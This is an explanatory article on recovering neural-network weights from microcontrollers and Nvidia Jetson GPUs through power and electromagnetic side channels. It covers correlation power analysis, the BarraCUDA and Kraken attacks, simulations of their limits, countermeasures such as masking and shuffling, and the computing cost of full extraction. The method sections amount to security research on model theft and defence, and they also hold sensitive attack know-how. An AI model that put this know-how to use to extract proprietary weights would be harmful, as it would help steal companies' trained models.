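# Recovering Every Weight of a Neural Network Through Side Channels: What It Costs and Why It Remains Hard

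## How can a chip's physical signals reveal a model's weights?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog", through a long series of multiplications and additions. Its weights are the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. Training sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the network's outputs fit a large collection of examples, and after that they normally stay fixed. Finding good weights is expensive because it takes carefully labelled data, days or weeks on specialised hardware and people whose skills are in high demand (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023, *BarraCUDA*). Someone who obtains the finished weights can skip this work, so companies often treat them as trade secrets.

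A chip that runs a neural network has to use its weights, and using them has physical effects. A side channel is a physical by-product of computation, such as a chip's power use or the electromagnetic waves around it, that carries information about the data being processed. An attacker can record these signals while the chip processes many inputs, then try to calculate which weights would have produced them. Researchers have recovered some weights this way, first from microcontrollers (the small processors in watches and household devices) and later from graphics processors (GPUs). But Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) write in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* that they know of no attack that has extracted all the layers of a trained network of realistic depth from such a device.

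### Layers and partial sums

Each layer of a network takes a list of numbers and produces another list, which becomes the input to the next layer. To compute each output number, the layer multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, usually adds another trained constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple activation function. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Dense and convolutional layers both compute weighted sums in this way. In a dense layer, every output has its own weight for every input. In a convolutional layer, the usual kind for images, a small grid of weights called a kernel slides across the picture, so the same few weights apply at every position.

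A processor cannot work out a long weighted sum in one go, because no single instruction takes an arbitrary number of arguments. It builds the total up in steps, and the running total at each step is a partial sum. In the simplest case each step adds one product:

z(i+1) = w(i)·x(i) + z(i), with z(0) = 0

Here w(i) is a weight, x(i) is the input it multiplies, and z(i) is the partial sum. With weights 3, 2 and 4 and inputs 1, 5 and 2, the partial sums are 3, 13 and 21.

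The attack is possible because each partial sum contains only one weight that was not in the sum before it. Suppose a kernel has nine weights in a 16-bit number format, and the attacker considers only values between −5 and 5, where Horvath and colleagues found most weights of trained convolutional networks. Each weight then has about 35,000 possible values. An attacker who could observe only the final total would have to consider all nine weights together, or close to 10^41 combinations. With the partial sums, the attacker can search for each weight separately, which takes about 318,000 trials in total. Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018) call this approach by its usual name, divide and conquer, in *CSI Neural Network*.

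The formula describes the easiest case for the attacker. Some GPU instructions add several products at once, so the partial sum they store depends on several unknown weights, which the attacker has to guess together. The order of the additions also differs between implementations. An attacker who gets the order wrong predicts partial sums that the chip never computed, so Horvath and colleagues begin by working out how the software on their target arranges the sum.

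### From bits to signals

Chips consist of transistors, and a transistor draws current when charge moves onto or off its gate. That current uses power and gives off electromagnetic radiation. As Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues explain in *Introduction to differential power analysis* (2011), different data switch different transistors, so power measurements contain information about the data. A trace is one recording of the signal while the network processes one input. It can range from thousands of points for a single multiplication to millions for a run of the whole network.

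To connect a trace with a partial sum, the attacker needs a leakage model, a rule that predicts the size of the signal from the value being computed. Most published work uses one of two such models, both based on counting bits.

The Hamming weight (HW) of a value is the number of 1 bits in it. Thirteen is 1101 in binary, so its Hamming weight is 3. Under this model, the signal at a given step is proportional to HW(z(i+1)).

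The Hamming distance between two values is the number of bits that change when one replaces the other. If a register holds 1 (binary 001) and the chip overwrites it with 4 (binary 100), two bits change, so the distance is 2. Under the Hamming distance model, the signal is proportional to HW(z(i) ⊕ z(i+1)), where ⊕ marks the bit positions where the two partial sums differ.

Whether Hamming weight or Hamming distance fits better depends on the hardware. Hamming weight usually describes a value travelling over a bus, the set of wires between memory and processor, while Hamming distance usually describes a new value replacing the old one in a register. On the microcontrollers that Batina and colleagues attacked, the bus returns to all zeros before each instruction, so the bits that change are the bits that are 1, and both models give the same result. Horvath and colleagues could use both models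 on their GPUs.

Both models are only rough approximations. They leave out everything else the chip is doing at the same moment, and they don't specify how many millivolts one extra bit corresponds to. The attack therefore has to rely on statistics over many traces.

### Where the method came from

The statistical methods come from attacks on ciphers. In June 1998, Kocher (1998) announced on a mailing list that he and his colleagues had tried a new kind of power analysis on a large number of smart cards, the chip cards used for payment and identification, and found every one vulnerable. *Differential Power Analysis*, by Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, gave the full account in 1999. Its main target was DES, then a very widely used cipher.

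DES mixes its key into the data in rounds, and in each round eight small lookup tables each take in six bits of the key. The attackers recovered the six bits for one table at a time. For each of the 64 possible values, they predicted one bit of an intermediate result, sorted the traces into two groups by whether the predicted bit was 1 or 0, and subtracted one group's average from the other's. If the guess is right, the difference shows spikes at the moments when the card handles that bit. A wrong guess sorts the traces more or less at random, so the difference is nearly flat. Eight searches of 64 guesses take 512 trials, while searching all 48 bits at once would take about 280 trillion. The last eight bits of the key are few enough to try exhaustively. The paper reports keys extracted from almost 50 products.

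In 2004 Eric Brier, Christophe Clavier and Francis Olivier published a version called correlation power analysis (CPA), which correlates traces with the output of a leakage model. People use the name for electromagnetic traces too. *CSI NN* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2019) applied CPA to neural networks, targeting the multiplication of a known input by a secret weight instead of a cipher's table lookup. It was, by its own account, the first work to use power or electromagnetic leakage mainly to reverse engineer a network.

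### How CPA finds one weight

The attacker runs the network on many known inputs and records one trace for each, then lists the values that the weight might have. For a 16-bit weight, this list of candidates can contain every representable number in a plausible range.

For each candidate, and for each input, the attacker computes the partial sum that the chip would have stored if the candidate were the true weight, and applies the leakage model to it. With 10,000 inputs this gives 10,000 predicted signal sizes per candidate. On the other side stand 10,000 measured ones, taken from each trace at the moment when the chip stored that partial sum. The attacker compares the two lists with Pearson's correlation coefficient:

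ρ = Σ(h − h̄)(t − t̄) / √( Σ(h − h̄)² · Σ(t − t̄)² )

Here h is the predicted signal for one input, t is the measured signal, and h̄ and t̄ are their averages over all inputs. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1. It doesn't depend on scale or constant offsets, which is useful because the attacker knows neither how strong the signal is per bit nor how much power the rest of the chip draws. More traces make it more reliable, because parts of the signal unrelated to the prediction tend to cancel out, though slowly. In the analysis by Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, what remains of them shrinks with the square root of the number of traces, so halving it takes four times as many.

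The attacker takes the candidate with the highest correlation as the recovered weight. Researchers who loaded the network themselves know the true value and can report its key rank, which is its position when the candidates are sorted by correlation. Rank 0 means the true value came first.

### A small example

In this example, the weights are whole numbers, the Hamming weight model holds, and there is no measurement noise. The inputs are 1 through 5, and the attacker wants to decide between two candidate weights, 3 and 6. The table gives each value in decimal and binary, followed by its number of 1 bits.

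| Input x | 3·x | 6·x | 1 + 3·x | 1 + 6·x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 = 11: 2 | 6 = 110: 2 | 4 = 100: 1 | 7 = 111: 3 |
| 2 | 6 = 110: 2 | 12 = 1100: 2 | 7 = 111: 3 | 13 = 1101: 3 |
| 3 | 9 = 1001: 2 | 18 = 10010: 2 | 10 = 1010: 2 | 19 = 10011: 3 |
| 4 | 12 = 1100: 2 | 24 = 11000: 2 | 13 = 1101: 3 | 25 = 11001: 3 |
| 5 | 15 = 1111: 4 | 30 = 11110: 4 | 16 = 10000: 1 | 31 = 11111: 5 |

If the partial sum before this step is zero, both candidates predict the same pattern (2, 2, 2, 2, 4), so CPA cannot separate them. More inputs would not help, because doubling a binary number shifts its bits one place to the left without changing the number of 1s. For the same reason, weights of 12 and 24 would fit equally well.

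Now suppose the previous partial sum is 1 and the attacker knows it. Candidate 3 predicts 1, 3, 2, 3, 1, and candidate 6 predicts 3, 3, 3, 3, 5. If the true weight is 3, the measured signal follows the first pattern, so candidate 3 has a correlation of 1 and candidate 6 has a correlation of about −0.56, and the attacker can tell them apart. The Hamming distance model also separates them, predicting 2, 2, 3, 2, 2 for candidate 3 and 2, 2, 2, 2, 4 for candidate 6.

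Real networks mostly use floating-point numbers, which have a milder form of the same problem. A computer stores each one as a sign, an exponent (a power of two) and a significand (the digits). Doubling a weight raises the exponent by one and leaves the significand unchanged. Qaiss and colleagues examined the first weight in a sum, where there is no previous partial sum to help the attacker. They compared the correct weight with its best-scoring rival that had the same significand but a different exponent. The Hamming weights of the two products differed by 0 or 1 in at least 98% of cases in each of the four layers for which they give figures. Because the difference varies with the input, CPA can still pick the right candidate in a noise-free simulation, where the attacker sees the leakage model's output without measurement error. The researchers warn that the choice can become extremely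 hard with noisy traces.

### From one weight to the next layer

Once the attacker has settled on a value for w(0), they can compute z(1) for every input, which leaves w(1) as the only unknown in z(2). They recover the remaining weights in the sum the same way, one at a time. This requires no new measurements, because each trace covers the whole computation and the attacker only has to look at a later point in it for each new weight. Horvath and colleagues collected their traces once and reused them for every weight.

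After recovering a full layer, the attacker calculates that layer's output for every recorded input. Those outputs are the inputs to the next layer, so the attacker can repeat the procedure there. Because the attacker calculates these deeper inputs from the recovered weights instead of observing them directly, a mistake in an early weight can make the predictions for later weights wrong.

Qaiss and colleagues found that the data in deep layers are less useful to the attacker than the data in the first. This weakens a claim by Batina and colleagues that this chain can extend through any number of layers and neurons, with effort growing linearly with the size of the network. They based the claim on experiments with up to three hidden layers (the layers between input and output). Extending the result to deeper networks sounds reasonable because the procedure is the same for every layer, but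 it assumes that the data stay equally useful.

### What the attacker needs to have

The usual attacker in these papers is passive and needs physical access to the device, as well as knowledge of the network's architecture and inputs. They do not exploit a bug, interfere with the computation or read the memory. Batina and colleagues expect a careful manufacturer to have locked the debugging ports that would let an attacker read the memory.

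Physical access is the most restrictive of these, because the attacker must measure the chip closely and repeatedly, and often has to open the casing.

Batina and colleagues read much of the network's architecture, meaning the number, types and sizes of its layers, from the traces instead of assuming it. They could identify activation functions by how long they took. On their chip, ReLU took about 6 microseconds and softmax, which is common in output layers, took about 814. They could count the neurons by looking at the traces. Boundaries between layers were harder to see, so they ran CPA on a neuron twice, once as if it belonged to the current layer and once as if it belonged to the next, and kept the version with the higher correlation. Later work tends to assume the architecture is known. Qaiss and colleagues defend this by arguing that architectures are often public or easy to infer,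 which seems fair for the standard image networks in these experiments but less so for a company's unpublished design.

The attacker has to know the inputs but does not always have to choose them. Random inputs were enough for Batina and colleagues. Horvath and colleagues did not need to control the inputs for 16-bit floating-point weights, but they did for 8-bit integer weights, to limit the number of joint guesses.

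These conditions fit a device at the edge of the network much better than a data centre. An edge device, such as a camera, a drone or a car, runs the model where the data arise. Companies do this to cut delays, to keep working without a connection and to avoid sending private data away. But the buyer of a smart camera owns the chip inside it, can take the camera apart and can show it any picture. A customer of a model in a data centre also knows the inputs but has no physical access to the processor. Software can read the power use of some processors, and researchers have worked out architectures from such readings, though Qaiss and colleagues suspect that the readings are too coarse to reveal weights. When Horvath and colleagues notified Nvidia of their attack, the company recommended that users prevent physical access to the hardware. A data centre can follow that advice, but a company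 that sells its model inside a camera cannot, because its customers have the hardware.

### What counts as recovery

An attacker can use a weight that is only approximately right, whereas a cipher key with one wrong bit is useless. In one test, Batina and colleagues searched only the leading digits of a weight whose true value was 0.89, and CPA selected a wrong candidate, 0.890625. They counted this as a success because an error of less than a thousandth still gives the attacker useful information.

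Recovered weights therefore need to be judged both by how close they are to the original values and by how much of the network they cover. Exact recovery means that the recovered weights match the stored ones in every bit, and bitwise accuracy is the share of weights that an attack recovers exactly. Functional recovery means that the weights are close enough for the copy to perform about as well as the original. Qaiss and colleagues check this by running both networks on the same test images. Full-model extraction means recovering the weights of all layers, whether exactly or functionally.

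An attack can recover weights exactly without extracting the full model, if it stops after the first layer. It can also cover every layer and produce a working copy in which many weights are slightly off. The difference between a working copy and an exact one matters a good deal for floating-point weights, because rounding can make two neighbouring candidates give the same partial sum, and the attacker then can't tell them apart from the traces.

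## How many weights have attacks on real chips recovered?

Attacks on real chips have recovered between a few weights and a claimed 9,564. Qaiss and colleagues point out that the targets were toy networks or, at most, the first two layers of larger ones. The figure of 9,564 is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper that reports it.

### Microcontrollers and FPGAs

*SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024), a survey of physical attacks on neural networks, lists eleven attacks that targeted weights. Two were on ordinary processors, one was on a GPU and eight were on FPGAs, chips whose circuits the customer can configure.

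Most of these attackers had few possible values to test for each weight. Three of the FPGA attacks targeted binary networks, in which a weight can take only two values, and another four targeted 8-bit integer weights, which can take 256. The two attacks on processors targeted 32-bit floating-point weights, which can take more than four billion values, but neither recovered every bit. According to the survey, Batina and colleagues recovered 7 bits of each weight, and Raphaël Joud and colleagues recovered 8 in a 2022 attack. That is enough for a close approximation, such as the 0.890625 recovered for a weight of 0.89. The survey's table lists how many bits of each weight the attackers recovered, but not how many weights they recovered from each network.

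The older chips were also slower and simpler. According to Horvath and colleagues, the microcontrollers in earlier attacks ran at 20 to 100 MHz, and the FPGAs for which they give a clock speed ran at 24 to 320 MHz. The GPUs they attacked ran at 625 and 920 MHz. A faster clock leaves less time between partial sums, so a small timing error is enough to make the attacker look at the wrong one. Parallelism also makes attacks harder, because an FPGA or GPU does many multiplications at once and their signals overlap, while a microcontroller does roughly one at a time. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, notes that even counting the layers is harder on parallel hardware.

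Some attacks on simple chips don't need CPA. *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) describes work by Saurav Maji and colleagues, who recovered models from three microcontrollers by simple power and timing analysis, which reads differences directly from a few traces instead of correlating thousands. The method worked for floating-point, fixed-point and binary networks. It depends on the chip using visibly different amounts of time or power for different values, which a careful programmer can avoid.

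### BarraCUDA: two edge GPUs

Horvath and colleagues presented BarraCUDA at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. As far as they know, it was the first attack to extract weights from a GPU through a physical side channel. They attacked two small Nvidia computers for edge devices, the Jetson Nano and the newer Jetson Orin Nano. Both ran a variant of EfficientNet, an image-classification network designed to need little computing power. The network had random weights instead of trained ones, so it is a poor stand-in for one that someone would want to steal.

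The October 2024 version of the paper gives these results, with the collection and alignment times for processing one image at a time:

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Weight format | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
| Layers attacked | First two convolutional layers | First convolutional layer |
| Traces needed per weight | Up to 20 million | 300,000 on average, up to 3 million |
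| Time to collect traces | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to align traces | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Parameters reported as extracted | 9,564 | 316 |

The attack needs preparation on a second board of the same type, where the attacker can set the weights. Horvath and colleagues first disassembled the GPU code to see which partial sums it computes and in what order. They then had to find when each partial sum appears in the trace. They recorded two sets of traces, one with a chosen weight held fixed and the other with that weight changing at random, while everything else stayed the same. Wherever the two sets differ by more than chance would explain, the signal depends on that weight. About 30,000 traces were enough to locate the first weight of a kernel. Recovering a weight takes far more traces, because the attacker has to tell thousands of candidates apart.

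The GPU runs many threads (separate strands of a computation) at once and doesn't always schedule them in the same order. Its clock is also not perfectly steady. The same partial sum therefore appears at slightly different points in different traces, so the researchers had to shift the traces until they lined up.

How far the attack could go depended on the number format. For 16-bit weights, the GPU uses an instruction that does two multiplications at once and adds each product to a separate running total. Each total gains one unknown weight per step, so the attacker faces about 35,000 candidates at a time, in both the first and second layers. For 8-bit weights, the GPU multiplies four pairs of numbers and adds all four products to a single total. Four unknown 8-bit weights have about 4.3 billion possible combinations. Horvath and colleagues avoided this in the first layer by giving the network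 an input with only one channel, as in a greyscale picture, so that each partial sum depended on one weight. The second layer has too many channels for that, so they stopped there.

They avoided the same problem in a separate test on a dense layer with 784 inputs and 512 outputs. They set three of every four inputs to zero, which removed three of the four weights from each sum. Recovering the remaining weight again took 300,000 traces on average. All the neurons in a dense layer receive the same inputs, so one set of traces works for every neuron.

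Another test had the Orin Nano process 16 images at once, which raised the number of threads in the first layer from 512 to 7,232. Despite the extra activity, 500,000 traces were still enough, because the chip can run only a limited number of threads at a time and works through the rest in turn. The main drawback was that collecting and aligning the traces took five days.

It is less clear how many weights BarraCUDA recovered. The paper's summary table gives 9,564 parameters for the Jetson Nano, but the text describes extracting "a kernel" from the first two layers, and the graphs show individual weights. When Qaiss and colleagues rebuilt the experiment, they counted 864 weights in the first layer and 288 in the second, or 1,152 in total. Biases can't account for the difference, since EfficientNet's convolutional layers normally have none and Horvath and colleagues added them only to the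 first layer. Perhaps their variant of the network had larger layers. The paper documents in detail only that the method works on particular weights in both layers, a weaker result than the complete recovery of both layers that the table suggests.

### Why a weak signal needs so many traces

The difference between 300,000 and 20 million traces comes from how strongly the correct candidate's predictions correlate with the signal. Over n traces, a candidate unrelated to what the chip computed still shows some correlation by chance, typically with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The attacker can recognise the correct candidate only if its true correlation, ρ, is several times larger than that, so the number of traces needed grows as 1/ρ².

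Some wrong candidates are harder to rule out because they predict almost the same signal as the right one. Let r be the correlation between the two predictions. For a weak signal, the number of traces needed to separate them is roughly

n ≈ 2k² / (ρ² · (1 − r))

where k is the safety margin in standard deviations. With a margin of 3 and ρ = 0.01, an unrelated rival (r = 0) takes about 180,000 traces to rule out, while a rival with r = 0.9 takes 1.8 million. In practice the attacker needs a somewhat larger margin, since with 35,000 candidates a few will be unusually lucky.

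This helps explain why the number of traces needed varied so much from weight to weight in BarraCUDA. All the weights were measured on the same noisy chip, but for some weights the wrong values were harder to distinguish from the correct one.

### Kraken: using more of each trace

An attacker who wants to use fewer traces has to raise the correlation. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) did this by predicting more of what the chip does at once. The target was again a Jetson Orin Nano, running a two-layer convolutional network with 8-bit weights. This time the network used Tensor Cores, GPU units that multiply small matrices in a single instruction. Large networks rely on them because they are much faster than general-purpose GPU cores, so an attack that works on them is more relevant to current practice. *Kraken* recovered all 288 weights of the first layer.

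A GPU runs its threads in groups of 32, called warps, whose members normally execute the same instruction together. In Kraken's target, one instruction multiplies a 16 × 16 block of inputs by a 16 × 8 block of weights and stores 128 results. Sixteen of those results use the same weights with different inputs. BarraCUDA would have predicted the signal from one of the sixteen and treated the others as noise. Kraken adds up the predicted bit changes for all of them:

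P = Σ HD(s(i), s′(i)), for i = 1 to 16

Here s(i) is the old value of the i-th partial sum, s′(i) is the new value that replaces it, and HD is the Hamming distance. The attacker then correlates the summed prediction with the measured signal. In an idealised case, where the sixteen results vary independently and contribute equally, the summed prediction correlates four times as strongly as a single prediction, and the attack needs one sixteenth as many traces. The other 112 results still add noise.

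The second improvement uses several moments of the same trace. The chip applies each kernel at many positions in the picture, so it uses every weight at several moments. Kraken adds the predictions for two or three of these moments, then adds the measured signal values and squares their total. Squaring worked best in the researchers' tests. They borrowed the idea of combining moments from attacks on protected cipher chips, where the attacker has to do this because no single moment reveals anything. In an unprotected network each moment already leaks information, so combining them only reduces the number of traces needed.

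Horvath and colleagues first report that Kraken's summed prediction needs 300,000 traces per weight on average, then give the average as 100,000 in the next sentence without explaining the difference. BarraCUDA needed 300,000 on average for 8-bit weights on the same type of board, although the Kraken paper contrasts its own result with the "millions" of traces in BarraCUDA. On this closest comparison, Kraken needed between a third as many traces and the same number. It also faced harder conditions, with a faster clock and more parallel hardware, so even an equal trace count would be a stronger result. In the best case, with three moments combined, the correct value of one example weight came first after about 10,000 traces. That figure depends on the measuring position, because not every position picks up several useful moments.

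Kraken also relies on choosing the inputs. A stored result on a Tensor Core can depend on up to 16 weights. In this network it depends on four, which again means about 4.3 billion combinations of 8-bit values. The researchers set three of the four matching inputs to zero and gave the fourth a random non-zero value, which left 256 candidates for the fourth weight. They suggest an attacker could instead set two inputs to zero and recover two weights together from 65,536 combinations. They expect an attack on all four at once to need more traces as well as more computation.

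Choosing inputs is easiest in the first layer, where the attacker supplies them. Even there, the attacker must control the exact numbers that reach the network, which may not be possible by holding a picture in front of a camera. The second layer's inputs come from the first, so the attacker can influence them only indirectly. BarraCUDA discusses two ways around this but tests neither. One is to use the weights already recovered to calculate which first-layer inputs would produce the zeros needed in later layers. The other is to use random inputs and keep only the traces in which the needed zeros occur, which ReLU makes fairly common. The number of recordings required depends on how often that happens. If each of three inputs were zero half of the time, independently of the others, one trace in eight would be usable, and 300,000 usable traces would require 2.4 million recordings.

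Qaiss and colleagues place Kraken among the attacks that assume earlier weights are known. This would be another limitation, because it leaves open how the method handles its own errors. Kraken states the assumption in its separate experiment on a language model, which targeted the eighth weight in a sum and took the first seven as given.

### Repeating BarraCUDA with a trained network

Qaiss and colleagues tried to find out how well BarraCUDA's measurements would work against a more realistic target. Three of BarraCUDA's five authors also worked on the study, so its criticism comes partly from the people who built the attack.

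They worked in simulation. For each input, they computed the bit changes that the leakage model predicts, then added random noise with a standard deviation of σ bits. No one can calculate BarraCUDA's noise level directly from its published material, so they simulated its set-up with random weights, random inputs and 12.24 million traces, and tried different values of σ until the simulated attack did about as well as the real one. The best match was σ = 850. The criterion for a match is based on personal communication with the BarraCUDA team, so an outsider cannot easily check it.

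This simulation also followed BarraCUDA in giving the attack the true values of all earlier weights and inputs each time it moved on to a new weight, even if it had recovered them incorrectly. A real attacker would not have that help. The researchers then ran a second simulation with the same noise and number of traces, but with a trained EfficientNet and natural images as inputs. This time the attack had to use its own earlier results, including any mistakes.

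| Share of weights recovered exactly | First layer (864 weights) | Second layer (288 weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, true earlier values supplied | 85.76% | 76.39% |
| Trained weights, errors carried forward | 33.9% | 1.74% |

The number of correct weights fell from 961 out of 1,152 to 298, of which only five were in the second layer. A trained eight-layer network gave a similar result for the first layer, 38.3%.

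The second simulation changes the weights, the inputs and the treatment of errors together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the drop. The percentages also count only exact matches, although a thief could use values that are nearly right. And the simulated attack uses a single moment for each weight, without Kraken's summing and combining, so a better attack on the same hardware might do better than 33.9%. Even so, the drop is large enough that BarraCUDA's success rate should be read as the rate for recovering one weight when everything before it is already known. The simulation suggests that 12 million traces would not be enough for someone starting with nothing to recover even the first layer of a trained network.

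### How noise affects a whole network

Qaiss and colleagues also asked how much noise an attack on all the layers could tolerate. They used the small eight-layer network, which has about 550,000 weights and classifies tiny photographs into ten categories. They aimed for functional recovery, which took about 5,000 traces without noise, about 200,000 at σ = 4, and about 400,000 at σ = 8. At σ = 16, 800,000 traces were not enough.

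These noise levels are easier to interpret as correlations. If each of the 16 bits in a partial sum changes at random half the time, the predicted signal has a standard deviation of 2. The correct candidate's correlation is then 2/√(4 + σ²).

| Noise σ | Correlation of the correct candidate | 1/ρ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 17 |
| 16 | 0.12 | 65 |
| 850 | 0.0024 | 181,000 |

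Going from no noise to a little noise multiplied the number of traces by 40, so the last column, which rises by a factor of 5, greatly understates the increase. Without noise, the correct candidate has a correlation of exactly 1, and the attacker can eliminate a rival with a single input for which its prediction differs. With any noise, the attacker needs enough such inputs to distinguish the difference from chance, and there may be very few of them for close rivals.

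The three examples that Qaiss and colleagues give fit later growth with the square of the noise just as well as the exponential growth they describe. Doubling the noise from 4 to 8 doubled the number of traces, and for 16 there is only a lower limit. The formula for ρ also gives growth with the square of the noise once the noise is much larger than the signal.

The difference matters a great deal at the real noise level, which is more than fifty times higher than the highest in this series. If the number of traces kept growing as 1/ρ² from σ = 8 onwards, a working copy of the small network at σ = 850 would take about 4 billion traces. BarraCUDA collected traces for ten days. If that yielded the full 20 million, the rate was 2 million a day, and 4 billion would take nearly six years. If the number grew exponentially instead, the attack would be infeasible. A method that needed a hundred times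 fewer traces would cut the six years to about three weeks. Kraken's best result is a saving of roughly that kind, but for one weight in one first layer. Nobody has yet shown such a saving in the deeper layers, where most of the weights are.

### What countermeasures would add

All these attacks were on unprotected targets. Horváth and colleagues list the absence of countermeasures as a general condition of the threat model they draw from the work they survey. Designers of cipher chips have used countermeasures for decades, and most of these would also work for neural networks, but with added overhead.

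Masking hides the values themselves by splitting each weight at random into two parts that add up to it, with a new split for every run. The chip multiplies both parts by the input and keeps two separate partial sums. Each sum is random on its own, so the correct candidate no longer correlates with the signal at any single moment. The attacker has to combine measurements from the two moments when the chip handles the parts, much as Kraken does. For a weak signal, the combined correlation is roughly the square of the original. An attack with ρ = 0.01, which took about 180,000 traces in the earlier example, would take on the order of 2 billion.

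Masking at least doubles the number of multiplications, because the chip has to compute on two parts. ReLU also needs more elaborate treatment, because it depends on the sign of the total, which neither part reveals. Masking suits integers better than floating-point numbers, since integer sums can wrap around at a fixed limit, which allows a part to be completely random. Anuj Dubey, Rosario Cammarota and Aydin Aysu presented MaskedNet in 2020 as the first hardware for running neural networks that aimed to protect against power side channels. How much masking would slow a GPU is still unknown. In BarraCUDA, Horvath and colleagues say only that it slows execution, which may be unacceptable in a real-time system, and neither they nor the Kraken team measured the slowdown.

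Shuffling changes the order of the values but not the values themselves. If the chip multiplies the nine weights of a kernel in a new random order each time, a given moment in the trace belongs to the target weight in only one run out of nine. The correlation at that moment falls to a ninth, and the attack needs about 81 times as many traces. An attacker who adds up the signal over all nine moments needs only about nine times as many. Shuffling hinders the attack more than these factors suggest in a neural network, because the previous partial sum also depends on the order, and the attacker needs that sum to predict the next step. But a random order interferes with loading neighbouring weights together, which is how a GPU gets its speed.

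Shielding and added noise both lower the signal-to-noise ratio, so the attacker needs more traces. If a metal cover halves the signal and the noise stays the same, the attacker needs four times as many. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues think metal shielding would be enough to stop measurements from a distance. They expect it to help less against the device's owner, who can take the cover off.

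Some protections need less extra computation because they fit the way networks compute. BarraCUDA suggests starting each sum with the bias instead of zero. The attacker would then have to guess the bias and the first weight together, which raises the number of possibilities from 35,000 to more than a billion, while the chip would do hardly any extra work. This protects only the start of each sum, and after that the attacker can again find the remaining weights one by one. It also doesn't work for the 8-bit networks in BarraCUDA, which store their biases in a different format from their running totals, or for EfficientNet's convolutional layers, which have no biases. Against the simpler timing attacks on microcontrollers, Maji and colleagues proposed a version of ReLU that takes the same time for every input and a special floating-point format. Fixes like these close only one leak each. For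 example, a chip that runs ReLU in constant time still gives off a signal that depends on its partial sums.

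## How much computation would it take to recover every weight?

An attacker can use one set of traces to recover many weights but must repeat the analysis for each one. Horvath and colleagues spent about twelve days collecting and aligning traces on the Jetson Nano. Their program then took 6 minutes to analyze each 16-bit weight, and 5 minutes for each 8-bit weight on the Orin Nano. At these rates, the nine weights of a small kernel take less than an hour to analyze. On a single GPU, analyzing about 2,900 16-bit weights would take as long as collecting and aligning the traces. EfficientNet-B0, the basic version of the network they attacked, has about 5.3 million weights.

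Some of the preparation also grows with the number of weights. Finding when the first weight appears in the signal took 30,000 traces on a second board. At 2 million traces a day, doing the same for all 5.3 million weights would take more than 200 years. An attacker would have to work out most of these times from the regular structure of the GPU code and test only a few of them.

### The cost of one weight

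CPA compares the predictions for every candidate with the measured signal, at every moment where the weight might show up. The total work is therefore roughly

steps ≈ N × C × n × s

where N is the number of weights, C is the number of candidates for each weight, n is the number of traces, and s is the number of time points that the attacker checks in each trace. In one step, the program multiplies a predicted signal by a measured one and adds the product to a running total. These totals make up the top half of the correlation coefficient, and they account for most of the calculation.

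The architecture determines N. The number of candidates depends on the number format and the range of values the attacker considers plausible. BarraCUDA had 35,330 candidates for a 16-bit weight and 256 for an 8-bit one. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues needed only 5,106 candidates per weight in the first layer of a language model, because the weights there are all smaller than 1 and the model uses a coarser 16-bit format.

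C rises steeply when a partial sum contains several unknown weights. At BarraCUDA's speed for 16-bit candidates, one GPU would take about 1.4 years to test the 4.3 billion combinations of four 8-bit weights. In a language model, the search for a single weight can be even larger, up to 44 bits.

BarraCUDA needed up to 20 million traces. Its program checks 32 time points for each weight, presumably because the GPU's timing varies. Testing 35,330 candidates against 20 million traces at 32 time points takes about 23 trillion steps per weight.

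The same formula gives a tiny number for a cipher. Qaiss and colleagues simulated a noise-free attack on AES, today's standard cipher, and recovered the full 16-byte key from fewer than ten traces. With 256 candidates for each byte and one time point, the attack takes about 40,000 steps for the whole key. A desktop computer does this almost instantly, so the amount of computation is rarely a concern in attacks on ciphers.

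### Totals for whole networks

Multiplying BarraCUDA's 6 minutes per weight by the number of weights gives the computing time for a whole network. The table shows this time in GPU-years (one GPU running for a year) and the cost at 2.16 dollars per GPU-hour, based on the price Qaiss and colleagues quote for a server with eight GPUs.

| Model size | GPU time at 6 minutes per weight | Cost at $2.16 per GPU-hour |
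|---|---|---|
| 5.3 million weights (EfficientNet-B0) | 60 years | $1.1 million |
| 1.24 billion weights (a small language model) | 14,000 years | $270 million |
| 175 billion weights (GPT-3) | 2 million years | $38 billion |

These totals are rough because the BarraCUDA paper doesn't say how many traces or which GPU the 6-minute figure is for. They also hold only if every weight is as easy to recover as the ones in the first two layers.

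At 5 minutes per weight, an 8-bit network would take a sixth less time than a 16-bit one. But BarraCUDA achieved that rate only where each partial sum had one unknown weight. If the attacker had to search for four weights at a time throughout EfficientNet-B0, the total would rise from 50 GPU-years to nearly 2 million. So attacking an 8-bit network could take somewhat less computation than attacking a 16-bit one, or far more, depending on whether the attacker can make the other three inputs zero.

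Horvath and colleagues write that they lacked the computing resources to extract the full network, but that a well-funded company or a state would have enough. The arithmetic supports this claim for a network the size of EfficientNet-B0, since a cost of a million dollars is a lot for a university group but fairly little for a large company.

### Using many GPUs at once

Using more GPUs reduces the time an attack takes but not the total computation. With 1,000 GPUs, the 60 GPU-years of computation for EfficientNet-B0 would take about three weeks, but the attacker would still have to pay for 530,000 GPU-hours. For a model with 175 billion weights, even 100,000 GPUs would need 20 years.

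The attacker also has to recover the layers in order, and the weights within each sum in order. However, the kernels within a layer are independent, so different GPUs can work on them at the same time.

The small eight-layer network of Qaiss and colleagues has about 550,000 weights. At 6 minutes per weight, one GPU would need about 6.3 years to recover them all. With 128 GPUs working in parallel, enough for one per kernel in the widest layers, the attack would take three weeks, because only 5,083 weights would have to be recovered one after another. That is the total for one kernel or neuron from each layer, including 27 weights for a kernel in the first layer and 2,048 for a neuron in the seventh. Most of the GPUs would be idle during the last layer, which has only ten neurons.

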